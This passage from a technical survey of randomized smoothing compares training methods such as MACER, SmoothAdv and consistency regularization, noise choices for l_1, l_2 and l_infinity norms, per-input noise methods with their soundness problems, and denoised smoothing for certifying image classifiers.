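| MACER, CIFAR-10 | 16 | none | 16 |
| SmoothAdv, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 3 to 88 |
| SmoothAdv, ImageNet | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| SmoothMix, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4 | about 12 |
| CAT-RS, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | about 24 |
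| CAT-RS, ImageNet | 2 | 1 | about 6 |

Salman and colleagues report that training on ImageNet with four graphics cards takes from two days with noise augmentation to six days with SmoothAdv. CAT-RS also needs 10,000 runs on noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image to compute its targets, or 500 million runs in total. This is nearly as much computation as the training itself, if one pass in the table takes about as much as three plain runs. The targets can be reused at other noise levels, and Jeong and colleagues found that the average prediction on the current noisy copies also works as a target.

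The extra computation in adversarial training does not always lead to a higher ACR. In the l_2 comparison by Jeong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, consistency regularization had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5 (0.720 versus 0.684), with 2 passes per image instead of 88. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv had the higher ACR (0.790 versus 0.756), using 22 passes. For l_1, an attack-free penalty is the better starting point because stability training has measured gains there and adversarial training does not.

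## Putting the certified radius into the loss

SmoothAdv and its successors use most of their computation to search for harmful perturbations. MACER ("maximizing the certified radius") skips the search and puts the radius formula into the loss. Zhai and colleagues developed it for Gaussian noise and the l_2 norm. A developer can replace the radius formula with the one for another noise distribution, but this changes which images the training favours.

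### Average probabilities in place of votes

A smoothed classifier can fail to reach a target radius on an image by predicting the wrong class or by predicting the right class with too small a radius. MACER's loss has a cross-entropy term for the first failure and a penalty on small radii for the second.

The radius in the penalty must change smoothly with the network's weights, but votes change in jumps. Zhai and colleagues therefore replace the vote share of a class with its average probability over the copies, as Salman and colleagues did in their attack. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) calls the average probability the softmax expectation and the vote share the multinomial expectation. Softmax is the function that turns class scores into probabilities.

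MACER brings the average closer to the vote share by multiplying the scores by a number β, the inverse temperature, before applying the softmax. With two classes, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.998 at β = 16, while 0.4 becomes 0.31 and 0.002. As β grows, every probability moves towards 0 or 1, so the average approaches the vote share.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian radius formula holds for a classifier that returns the class with the highest average probability, so the penalty uses the true certified radius of a slightly different classifier. They still certify with votes, which consistently gave larger radii than averages when they certified nine CIFAR-10 networks both ways, partly because the confidence bound for votes is tighter.

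### The loss and one training step

Let a_y be the average sharpened probability of the true class and a_c the highest average among the other classes. The radius used in training is

R̃ = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a_y) − Φ⁻¹(a_c)),

and the loss is

−log f̄(x)_y + w × max(R_max − R̃, 0),

where the second term applies only if the true class has the highest average. This term is a hinge: it falls in a straight line as R̃ grows and stays at zero once R̃ reaches the cap R_max. Sharpening the first term as well can make training unstable, so Zhai and colleagues apply a large β only to the hinge.

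The cap keeps the gradients finite. The slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 1, so maximizing R̃ directly would produce very large gradients on the images the network is most confident about. Zhai and colleagues set the cap at 4σ, just above 3.81σ, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. A cap of σ lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 26% at σ = 0.25 and l_2 radius 0.75.

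For one image of a cat at σ = 0.5, with w = 4 and R_max = 2, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw 16 noisy copies and run the network on each.
2. Average the probabilities. Suppose "cat" has an average of 0.80 without sharpening, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.22.
3. Check that "cat" has the highest average. If it did not, the step would skip the hinge and use only the cross-entropy.
4. Find the runner-up. Suppose the sharpened averages are 0.90 for "cat" and 0.06 for "dog".
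5. Compute R̃ = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55) = 0.71. The hinge is 4 × (2 − 0.71) = 5.16.
6. Add the two terms, average the total of 5.39 with the losses of the other images in the batch, and update the weights once.

The hinge dominates the loss even for this fairly reliable image. It also makes the loss jump upwards by up to 8 in this example when an image goes from misclassified to barely classified correctly. The jump does not disturb training because the gradients on both sides of it push the prediction towards the true class.

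### Results in l_2

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, MACER took 39% less training time than SmoothAdv and reached a slightly higher average certified radius. Zhai and colleagues ran both methods on the same four graphics cards.

| Training | Hours | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at l_2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 53.9 | 0.470 | 67% | 49% |
| SmoothAdv | 193.1 | 0.528 | 65% | 56% |
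| MACER | 117.9 | 0.544 | 68% | 57% |

At σ = 0.5, MACER had higher clean accuracy than SmoothAdv (64% compared with 54%) but certified fewer images at radius 1.5 (31% compared with 37%).

Whether MACER trains faster than SmoothAdv depends on the number of attack steps. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* repeated the comparison with one attack step instead of two, and SmoothAdv was faster (48 hours compared with 70) and had a higher ACR (0.519 compared with 0.438). MACER runs two noisy copies of each image for 120 epochs, or 240 passes per image. SmoothAdv runs for 90 epochs, which takes 270 passes with two attack steps and 180 with one. MACER's low ACR is harder to explain, but it is below what Zhai and colleagues report for plain noise augmentation, so the retrained network may have been a poor one.

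Retests on smaller datasets also reduced MACER's lead. Jeong and Shin certified the published CIFAR-10 networks on the full test set and found ACRs of 0.531, 0.691 and 0.744 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with the original 0.556, 0.726 and 0.792. They traced the difference to the 500 consecutive test images used in the original evaluation. On MNIST at σ = 1, they had to lower the penalty weight from 16 to 6 for training to succeed, and MACER then had a lower ACR than noise augmentation (1.570 compared with 1.620). Zhai and colleagues had found a higher ACR for MACER, but their noise-augmentation network was much weaker, with an ACR of 1.417.

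The hinge itself raises the radius. With w = 0, MACER reduces to cross-entropy on the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.488 for this version, compared with 0.416 for noise augmentation and 0.556 for the full method. At σ = 0.5, the corresponding values were 0.515, 0.491 and 0.726. The hinge therefore accounts for about half of the gain over noise augmentation at σ = 0.25 and nine tenths at σ = 0.5. The rest comes from the averaged loss, the extra noisy copies and the longer training.

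The hinge can also be combined with adversarial training. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* introduces AdvMacer, which computes both loss terms at the perturbed image that SmoothAdv finds. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, this raised the ACR from 0.758 to 0.794 and clean accuracy from 45.8% to 47.6%, with the same training time as SmoothAdv. These figures again come from 500 test images, too few to establish a two-point difference in accuracy.

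### The radius loss for other noise

Nobody appears to have published a version of MACER for l_1 or l_infinity. The methods that build on it keep its Gaussian noise. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) combines MACER with a separate σ for each image, and *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) also starts from the Gaussian radius. *UniCR* enlarges radii in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, but by adjusting the noise rather than training the network. The derivation below therefore relies on published radius formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it in training.

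R̃ becomes the radius formula of the new noise, with the average probability in place of p_A. The result is still a valid radius for the averaging classifier. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* derives the Laplace formula for any function with values between 0 and 1, which includes average probabilities, and the overlap argument for uniform noise also covers such functions.

The slope dR/dp_A determines how much an image gains from a small increase in p_A. For the l_1 norm, Yang and colleagues showed that the radius is the p_A quantile of the noise in one coordinate, so the slope is 1 divided by the noise density at that quantile. This gives

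- σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) for Gaussian noise, where φ is the standard normal density;
- λ/(1 − p_A) for Laplace noise;
- 2λ for uniform noise, whatever the value of p_A.

At σ = 1, the slopes are:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.5 | 70.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 297 | 707 | 3.5 |

With uniform noise, raising one image's probability from 0.60 to 0.70 adds the same radius, 0.35, as raising another's from 0.89 to 0.99. With Gaussian noise, the second image gains four times as much as the first (1.10 compared with 0.27), and with Laplace noise about eight times as much (1.70 compared with 0.20). The hinge for uniform noise is therefore a linear margin loss, which, unlike the hinges for Gaussian and Laplace noise, does not favour images already near certainty.

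Training changes p_A only through the class scores, and the softmax flattens near certainty, which offsets part of the radius's slope in p_A. Suppose there are two classes, every noisy copy gives the true class the same probability, and β is 1. The next table shows how fast the radius grows and cross-entropy falls as the difference between the two scores increases.

| Probability of the true class | Gaussian radius | Laplace radius | Uniform radius | Cross-entropy |
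|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 |

Under uniform noise, the gradient of the radius fades at almost the same rate as that of cross-entropy, so the hinge mostly just gives correctly classified images more weight. With w = 4 and σ = 1, it would multiply their gradients by 8 to 15 and leave those of misclassified images unchanged. That could hurt clean accuracy, so a much smaller w than Zhai and colleagues used would be a better starting point.

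The cap may be the more useful part of the hinge for l_1. With uniform noise, the certified radius cannot exceed λ, or 1.73σ, so a cap of 4σ would never take effect. A cap at the target radius would limit the hinge to images that are classified correctly but not yet certified at that radius. For an l_1 radius of 4 at σ = 3.5, those are the images with p_A between 0.5 and 0.83.

Under Laplace noise, the effect on the scores does not fade, since each extra unit of score difference adds about λ to the radius, so the hinge would keep pushing the scores of confident images apart until they reached the cap. This could help at large l_1 radii, where the Laplace formula is strongest, but networks with Laplace noise start far behind those with uniform noise.

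The certified radius under splitting noise is λ(p_A − p_B), so its hinge is also linear. The gradients with respect to the pixels are zero under this noise, which obstructs SmoothAdv but not MACER, because MACER uses only the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

For l_infinity, the Gaussian radius is the l_2 radius divided by √d. If the cap is also divided by √d, the hinge becomes the l_2 hinge divided by √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so multiplying the hinge weight w by 55.4 restores the original loss exactly. Training with MACER for l_2 is therefore equivalent to training with it for l_infinity. In Jeong and Shin's evaluation on the full test set, the MACER network with σ = 0.25 certified 55.8% of images at l_2 radius 0.5, which corresponds to l_infinity radius 2.3/255.

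The preference for confident images depends on the norm as well as the noise. In high dimensions, the l_infinity radius for Laplace noise is about λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which has the same shape as the Gaussian radius. With Laplace noise, training for l_infinity would therefore favour near-certain images less than training for l_1 would.

### When averages and votes disagree

The average probability of the correct class can rise without any change in the votes. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten noisy copies of a cat image correctly. A training step could make its predictions on those eight more confident, which leaves the votes unchanged, or it could correct the other two.

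| | Before | First effect | Second effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" on eight copies | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "cat" on the other two | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Votes for "cat" | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average at β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Average at β = 16 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.991 |

Without sharpening, the average rises much more in the first case, even though the certified radius doesn't change there. At β = 16, the average correctly rises only in the second case.

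However, sharpening weakens the gradient on the copies that most need to change. For a copy with a probability of 0.30, the derivative of the sharpened probability with respect to the score difference drops from 0.21 at β = 1 to 0.00002 at β = 16. The hinge then mainly affects copies close to the decision boundary, while the cross-entropy term provides most of the gradient for clearly wrong ones.

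The experiments by Zhai and colleagues fit this trade-off. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the ACR was 0.513 at β = 1, 0.556 at β = 16 and 0.517 at β = 64. At σ = 0.5, it stayed between 0.696 and 0.719 from β = 1 to β = 32, then fell to 0.579 at β = 64. Even the unsharpened average, at β = 1, is therefore a usable approximation of the votes.

One reason is that a high average guarantees a high vote share. A copy that votes for a wrong class gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the average is at most p_A + (1 − p_A)/2. Therefore p_A is at least twice the average minus 1. For example, an average of 0.99 means p_A is at least 0.98.

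At σ = 1 and an average of 0.99, the radius from votes can be smaller than the one used in training by at most 0.27 for Gaussian noise, 0.49 for Laplace noise and 0.035 for uniform noise. The surrogate is therefore most accurate for uniform noise when the average is close to 1. The guarantee holds for the exact average over the noise, but training estimates that average from only a few noisy copies of each input.

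With few noisy copies of each input, the estimate can be badly wrong. With one copy, the average is that copy's probability, and the hinge rewards confidence on every copy the classifier happens to get right. At σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues found an ACR of 0.306 with one copy, 0.589 with two and 0.712 with sixteen. The one-copy result was well below that of noise augmentation. Extra copies take more memory. In Jeong and Shin's tests, MACER used 9.4 GB of graphics memory, while noise augmentation, consistency regularization and SmoothAdv each used about 3 GB.

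An unsharpened average can also understate the radius, an objection Jeong and Shin raise against averaging in general. On the MNIST image they examined, the gap between the log-probabilities of the true class and the most likely other class was much larger and more variable under MACER than under their method.

Consistency regularization, which does not estimate the radius, did at least as well as MACER in the l_2 comparison. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with w = 10, it had an ACR of 0.725 and a clean accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 0.691 and 64.2% for MACER. It also trained in 8.7 hours instead of 14.1. At σ = 1, the two methods had nearly the same ACR. For l_1 with uniform noise, where the radius hinge mostly reweights cross-entropy, the consistency penalty is more promising to try first.

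## Fitting the noise to the norm and the input

MACER keeps the noise fixed and adjusts the network to enlarge the radius. Other methods adjust the noise, either once for a given norm and dataset or separately for every input. Adjusting the noise per input gives the largest reported gains in certified accuracy, but most of those figures do not hold for a classifier that sets its noise anew for each image.

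### A numerical certificate for any noise

A search over noise distributions needs the radius for each candidate, and the Wulff crystals settle the best shape only for p_A just above one half. *UniCR* computes the radius numerically, without a separate derivation for each noise and norm:

1. Estimate p_A by voting, as usual.
2. Choose a direction and a trial length for the attack.
3. Draw noise samples, compute how much the attack changes the density at each one, and use the results to find the worst-case region for the top class.
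4. Compute how much of the shifted noise falls in this region, and adjust the length by binary search until the share is one half.
5. Try other directions with particle swarm optimization, in which a population of candidates drifts towards the best ones found so far. Return the smallest length in the chosen norm.

Steps 2 to 5 need only the noise density, not the network, and certification takes less than 10 seconds per image.

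The result is an approximation, and its main error is to overstate the radius, which is unsafe. The true radius is the minimum over all directions, so the search returns too large a value if it misses the worst one. The close match with known formulas suggests that the search usually succeeds. For Pareto noise, *UniCR* finds larger l_1 radii than Yang and colleagues proved and concludes that their bound is loose, but a failed search would produce the same gap.

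### Two levels of noise optimization

*UniCR* uses the procedure to tune noise with density proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β) in each coordinate. Laplace noise has β = 1, Gaussian noise has β = 2, and the density approaches uniform noise as β grows. The tuning takes two forms:

- C-OPT looks for one noise distribution for the whole dataset. It trains a new network for each candidate and keeps the one with the largest area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the best noise level at each radius.
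- I-OPT keeps a network trained with standard noise. For each test input, it changes α and β in small steps as long as the radius grows.

The table shows the best β that C-OPT found on MNIST and how I-OPT affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The standard noise is Laplace for l_1 and Gaussian for the other norms.

| Norm | Best β (C-OPT) | Gain in area over standard noise | CIFAR-10 radius | Standard noise | I-OPT |
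|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.75 | 3.3% | 1 | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| l_2 | 2.25 | 0.4% | 1 | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| l_infinity | 2.25 | 0.1% | 4/255 | 21.8% | 30.4% |

*UniCR* concludes from the MNIST results that Gaussian noise is not optimal for l_2 and l_infinity. The differences in area, 0.4% and 0.1%, are too small to show this, because retraining the same network could easily change the area by as much. The l_1 result is more informative. Noise with β below 1 has heavier tails than Laplace noise, which helps on MNIST because p_A is high on most images.

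In the same l_1 search, near-uniform noise (β = 5) gave an area of only 1.89, compared with 2.74 for Laplace noise. The search stopped at σ = 1, which is too low for large radii under uniform noise, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues. Their uniform networks certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images at l_1 radius 1, compared with the 22.4% that I-OPT reached from a Laplace network. For l_1, starting with a better distribution therefore matters more than fine-tuning a poor one.

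The I-OPT gains may come more from the noise level than from the shape, since changing α changes both the level and the radius. The gains were also smaller on ImageNet. For a Gaussian network at σ = 1, I-OPT raised the average radius from 0.95 to 0.98 in l_1 and l_2, and from 0.63/255 to 0.72/255 in l_infinity. For the 20% of images with the largest l_2 radii, the average fell from 2.43 to 2.36. With the 1,000 samples used there, the Gaussian radius cannot exceed 2.46, so these images were already close to the limit.

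### A different scale for each coordinate

The noise so far has the same spread in every coordinate. Anisotropic noise has different spreads, for example less noise at the centre of a picture than at its edges. Its certificate follows from rescaling the coordinates so that the noise has the same spread in each.

Let ε be ordinary noise with certified radius R in some l_p norm, and let S be an invertible matrix. The smoothed classifier now runs the base classifier f on x + Sε. Define a second classifier h(z) = f(Sz). For any perturbation δ,

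f(x + δ + Sε) = h(S⁻¹x + S⁻¹δ + ε).

The right-hand side is ordinary smoothing of h at the point S⁻¹x, with perturbation S⁻¹δ. The ordinary certificate therefore applies, and the prediction stays the same as long as

‖S⁻¹δ‖_p < R,

where R comes from the usual formula, with p_A measured under the scaled noise. Adding a constant offset to the noise does not change the result, because h can absorb it.

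If S is diagonal with positive scales s_1, …, s_d, this condition divides each δ_i by s_i. Each quotient has magnitude at most |δ_i| / s_min, where s_min is the smallest scale, so every perturbation with ‖δ‖_p < s_min × R meets the condition. A perturbation of size s_min × R in only the coordinate with the smallest scale reaches the limit, so the largest unscaled l_p ball inside the certified region has radius s_min × R.

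Suppose an input has two coordinates with scales 0.5 and 2, and R = 1 in l_2. The certified region is an ellipse with semi-axes 0.5 and 2. Its plain radius is 0.5, but its area equals that of a circle of radius 1. Papers on anisotropic noise often report the radius of that circle, which is R times the geometric mean of the scales.

In high dimensions, the volume measure can hide a serious weakness. If one of 3,072 pixel values has a scale of 0.01 and the rest have a scale of 1, the geometric mean is 0.9985, but the plain radius is only 0.01R, and an attacker can change the weak pixel value. *ANCER* (2021) guards against this by maximizing the volume for each input while keeping the plain radius at least as large as with the best equal scales.

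If Gaussian noise has unequal scales across coordinates but the same scales on every input, a suitable base classifier can match its plain radius using equal noise at the smallest scale. The unequal noise is the sum of this equal noise and independent extra noise on the coordinates with larger scales. A base classifier that adds the extra noise itself therefore has the same p_A under the equal noise, and the same radius. Any measured gain in plain radius must come from how well the network trains.

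### UCAN

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, present a method called UCAN, which applies this change of units to a range of noise distributions and norms. They set the scales in three ways:

- A fixed pattern increases the scale with distance from the centre of the image.
- A small network learns one map of scales and offsets for the whole dataset, together with the base classifier. The training loss rewards either the average scale, to enlarge the volume, or the smallest scale, to enlarge the plain radius.
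- Another small network reads each image and produces an offset and a scale for every pixel value of that image.

In the l_2 experiments with Gaussian noise, the fixed pattern raised certified accuracy, measured by plain radius, only slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10. The map learned for the whole dataset gave a modest gain in plain radius and a large gain in volume, which fits the argument above.

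The per-image version gave large gains in both measures. The table below shows its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by plain l_1 radius, alongside the best earlier result that Hong and colleagues cite.

| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, per image | 84% | 82% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian, per image | 81% | 77% | 72% | 66% | 56% | 0% |
| Laplace, per image | 75% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 52% | 46% |
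| Best earlier result | 74% | 62% | 55% | 48% | 40% | 33% |

Uniform noise does best up to radius 1.5, Gaussian noise from 2 to 3, and Laplace noise from 3.5. The zeros occur because the largest possible radius at σ = 1 is 1.73 for uniform noise and 3.81 for Gaussian noise. For l_infinity, Gaussian noise does best, with 81% at radius 2/255 and 48% at 16/255. These per-image figures assume that the noise stays the same when an attacker changes the image. The soundness objection below concerns this assumption.

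### A noise level for each input

A simpler approach keeps equal scales and chooses only σ for each image. Images farther from a decision boundary can tolerate more noise. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* uses nearly the same radius estimate as MACER's loss but holds the network fixed and adjusts σ by gradient ascent. This lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one test image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

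The search can also run during training. Each image then receives noise at its own current σ, which carries over from one epoch to the next. The rest of the training method stays the same. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l_2 radius 0.5, using the best of three training noise levels.

| Training method | Fixed σ | σ per image, certification only | σ per image, training and certification |
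|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| MACER | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

Most of the gain does not require retraining. Using the search during training too raised certified accuracy at this radius but lowered the ACR, from 0.784 to 0.764 for noise augmentation and from 0.841 to 0.807 for MACER. Best clean accuracy changed little, except for MACER with the search in training, where it rose from 78.8% to 82.4%.

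*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* also reports l_1 results with uniform noise, where the search maximizes λ(p_A − p_B). At l_1 radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet. At radius 1, it rose from 0% to 46% on ImageNet, but the fixed noise had λ of at most 1, which limited every certified radius to at most 1. Yang and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 1 with fixed uniform noise at higher levels. The gain at radius 0.5 is therefore better evidence for choosing λ per image.

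Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, use a faster search called QCRS. As σ grows from zero, the radius usually rises to a single peak and then falls, because the noise eventually reaches too many points of other classes. They found this shape for 97% to 98% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% to 93% of ImageNet images. The single peak allows QCRS to use binary search. At each step, it estimates the radius slightly above and slightly below the current σ and keeps the half of the interval towards which the radius rises. Six steps narrow σ to within 0.006 on the interval from 0.12 to 0.5. The search makes certification take about 7% longer.

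These are the ACRs on CIFAR-10 for l_2, with networks trained at σ = 0.25:

| σ at certification | Noise augmentation | MACER |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.423 | 0.518 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.448 | 0.561 |
| QCRS | 0.512 | 0.715 |

QCRS brings an ordinary network almost to the ACR of MACER without retraining, and combining the two methods raises it further. At a training noise level of 0.5, the ACR was 0.662 with QCRS alone, 0.669 with MACER alone and 0.786 with both. Kung and Chen attribute the gain from QCRS mainly to a higher maximum radius, since easy images can be certified with more noise than the network was trained on. They leave other norms to future work. The same search would apply to uniform noise if the l_1 radius also had a single peak as λ grows.

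### The soundness objection

A certificate for x applies to a smoothed classifier that uses the same noise at every neighbouring input. If the classifier sets σ separately for each input, a neighbour may get a different σ, and the certificate does not cover that case.

Suppose the search chooses σ = 0.5 for the cat picture and certifies an l_2 radius of 0.81. An attacker then changes the picture by 0.3. The search chooses σ = 0.2 for the changed picture, and at this noise level most votes go to "dog". The prediction has changed well inside the supposedly certified radius, although every vote count was correct.

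Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much σ can differ between two inputs before p_A at the first gives no guarantee at the second. With p_A = 0.999 on CIFAR-10, the second input's σ must be at least 95.3% of the first's, and on ImageNet at least 99.4%. Below these limits no certificate is possible, however close the two inputs are.

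The limits are so strict because the length of a noise vector hardly varies in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, almost all noise vectors have a length between 26.6 and 28.8 at σ = 0.5, and between 24.0 and 25.9 at σ = 0.45. The two sets of noisy inputs therefore barely overlap, even when they are centred on the same input. A base classifier could answer "cat" at the larger distances from that input and "dog" at the smaller ones, so its votes at one noise level don't prove anything about its votes at the other.

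C-OPT, fixed patterns and dataset-wide scale maps avoid the objection because they give every input the same noise. The objection does apply to I-OPT, and the main text of *UniCR* does not answer it.

### Ways to restore the guarantee

One answer is to let σ change only very slowly across inputs. Súkeník and colleagues derive a valid certificate for this case and set σ from an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images. In their main experiments, σ could change by at most 1% to 2% per unit of l_2 distance. The method raised the maximum certifiable radius and did not significantly change clean accuracy. It improved on fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but did worse overall at σ = 0.5.

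*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* instead adds a memory of earlier inputs, their predictions and their certified regions. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different prediction, it receives the stored prediction, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside the stored region but their regions overlap and their predictions differ, the new region shrinks until the overlap is gone. In the experiments, regions with different predictions never overlapped, so the memory did not reduce any reported radius. This is weak evidence that such overlaps would not occur under attack, because a test set contains no attacked copies of its own images.

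With a memory, predictions depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If an attacked image arrives first, the memory stores its wrong prediction, and the original image may then receive the same prediction. Súkeník and colleagues make this objection to a closely related method and add that restarting the system erases the earlier guarantees. Hong and colleagues say that *ANCER* also relies on stored noise parameters. Kung and Chen suggest deploying QCRS with either the same memory or one constant σ, and acknowledge that this may limit its practical use.

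Hong and colleagues answer the objection for UCAN by computing the noise from the clean image and keeping it fixed for all perturbations. This makes the theorem correct, but it then applies to a classifier that nobody can deploy, because a deployed system receives the attacked image and has no access to the clean one. UCAN's prediction algorithm generates the noise from the image it receives.

The per-image offset makes this gap especially serious. Suppose the small network adds a strong pattern to every clean cat picture. The base classifier can then recognize the pattern under any amount of noise, and p_A is close to 1. An attacker who fools the small network removes the pattern and the prediction that depends on it, but the certificate does not cover this attack.

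The reported figures suggest that something like this happens. An l_infinity radius of 16/255 at σ = 1 requires a p_A of at least 0.9997, and UCAN reports that radius for 48% of CIFAR-10 images. Cohen and colleagues' ordinary network classified only 47% of images correctly at the same noise level, even with no minimum radius. Hong and colleagues also observe that the small network produces large offsets to compensate for the strong noise. The per-image UCAN results are therefore not comparable with valid certificates in any norm.

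*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies the choice of σ. A second smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, picks σ from a short list. If its choice is constant within a distance R_σ of x, every input in that ball uses the same σ, so the usual certificate, with radius R_c, applies there. The prediction is therefore constant within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Because the two certificates' failure probabilities add up, each is allowed half of the usual 0.001.

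Sun and colleagues estimate the radius of each training image at every σ on the list, using 100 noisy copies, and train the second classifier to favour the levels with large radii. They add Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty to enlarge R_σ. They then fine-tune the main classifier at the chosen noise levels. Certification takes 60% longer than with fixed noise. The table shows their l_2 results on ImageNet.

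| Noise | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Certified choice between the two | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius, one of the fixed levels does better than the certified choice, although only the last row uses a fine-tuned classifier. The advantage of the certified choice is that a single system covers both small and large radii. A developer who cares about only one radius does better with a fixed σ suited to it.

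The argument also works in other norms if both classifiers have certificates in the same norm. For l_1, for example, both could use splitting noise, and the second could set λ for the first. Sun and colleagues tested only l_2.

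## Reusing pretrained models and extra data

The training methods described so far all start from an untrained network and use only the labelled images of one dataset. Training can also use other images and existing networks. For l_1, extra images have produced small measured gains. The evidence for denoisers and for copying a robust network comes mainly from Gaussian noise and l_2.

### Extra images

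Yang and colleagues added outside images to the training of their l_1 networks for CIFAR-10, which use uniform noise and stability training. They tried two ways of doing this:

- Pretraining: they first trained the network on a downsampled version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. They then replaced the final layer and continued training on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate.
- Pseudo-labels: they mixed CIFAR-10 with 500,000 images from a large unlabelled collection, using labels that a CIFAR-10 network had predicted. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

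The table shows the best certified accuracy at each l_1 radius. The last row repeats the results of Levine and Feizi for splitting noise with noise augmentation alone.

| Training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| The same with pseudo-labelled images | 74% | 63% | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| The same with pretraining | 74% | 62% | 48% | 40% | 33% |
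| Splitting noise, no extra images | 72% | 63% | 51% | 43% | 34% |

Extra images help at the smallest and largest radii and make almost no difference in between. When Levine and Feizi reran the experiments without extra data, their results differed from the published ones by up to 1.5 percentage points, so the changes at radii 2 and 3 could be due to chance.

Splitting noise does at least as well at radius 1 and above without outside images. Levine and Feizi did not test their method with extra data. Neither pretraining nor pseudo-labelling depends on the type of noise, so a developer could easily combine them with splitting noise, but the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

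### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier and leaves that classifier unchanged. Certification adds noise to the input, runs the denoiser and then the classifier, and counts the votes as usual. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier, so the certificate applies to the combination and not to the original classifier alone. The denoiser only has to remove the smoothing noise, whose distribution the developer has chosen, and not an attacker's perturbation.

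In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues train a separate denoiser for each noise level. The usual loss for this task is the mean squared difference between the denoised and the original pixel values, which takes no account of the classifier. They therefore also use the loss

−log F(D(x + δ))_c,

where D is the denoiser, F gives the frozen classifier's probabilities, and c is the class that this classifier predicts on the clean image. This trains the denoiser to preserve whatever the classifier needs for its original prediction. On CIFAR-10, it gave higher certified accuracy than the squared error. Neither loss requires labels.

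The second loss needs gradients through the classifier, which are unavailable if a company offers the classifier only as an online service. In that case, Salman and colleagues train the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins, using 14 for CIFAR-10. They applied this version to image services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

The table compares both versions with noise augmentation. It gives certified accuracy in l_2, with clean accuracy in brackets.

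| Dataset and l_2 radius | Noise augmentation | Denoiser, with gradients | Denoiser, with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 59% (77%) | 56% (72%) | 45% (81%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45% (77%) | 41% (62%) | 20% (68%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 21% (65%) | 19% (44%) | 13% (21%) |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 52% (70%) | 33% (60%) | 31% (56%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 39% (62%) | 14% (38%) | 12% (34%) |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained with gradients comes within 4 points of noise augmentation in certified accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy by up to 21 points. The gap in certified accuracy is much wider on ImageNet. Training may explain part of this gap, because Salman and colleagues lacked the computing power to train ImageNet denoisers from scratch with the better loss. They used it only to fine-tune denoisers trained on squared error.

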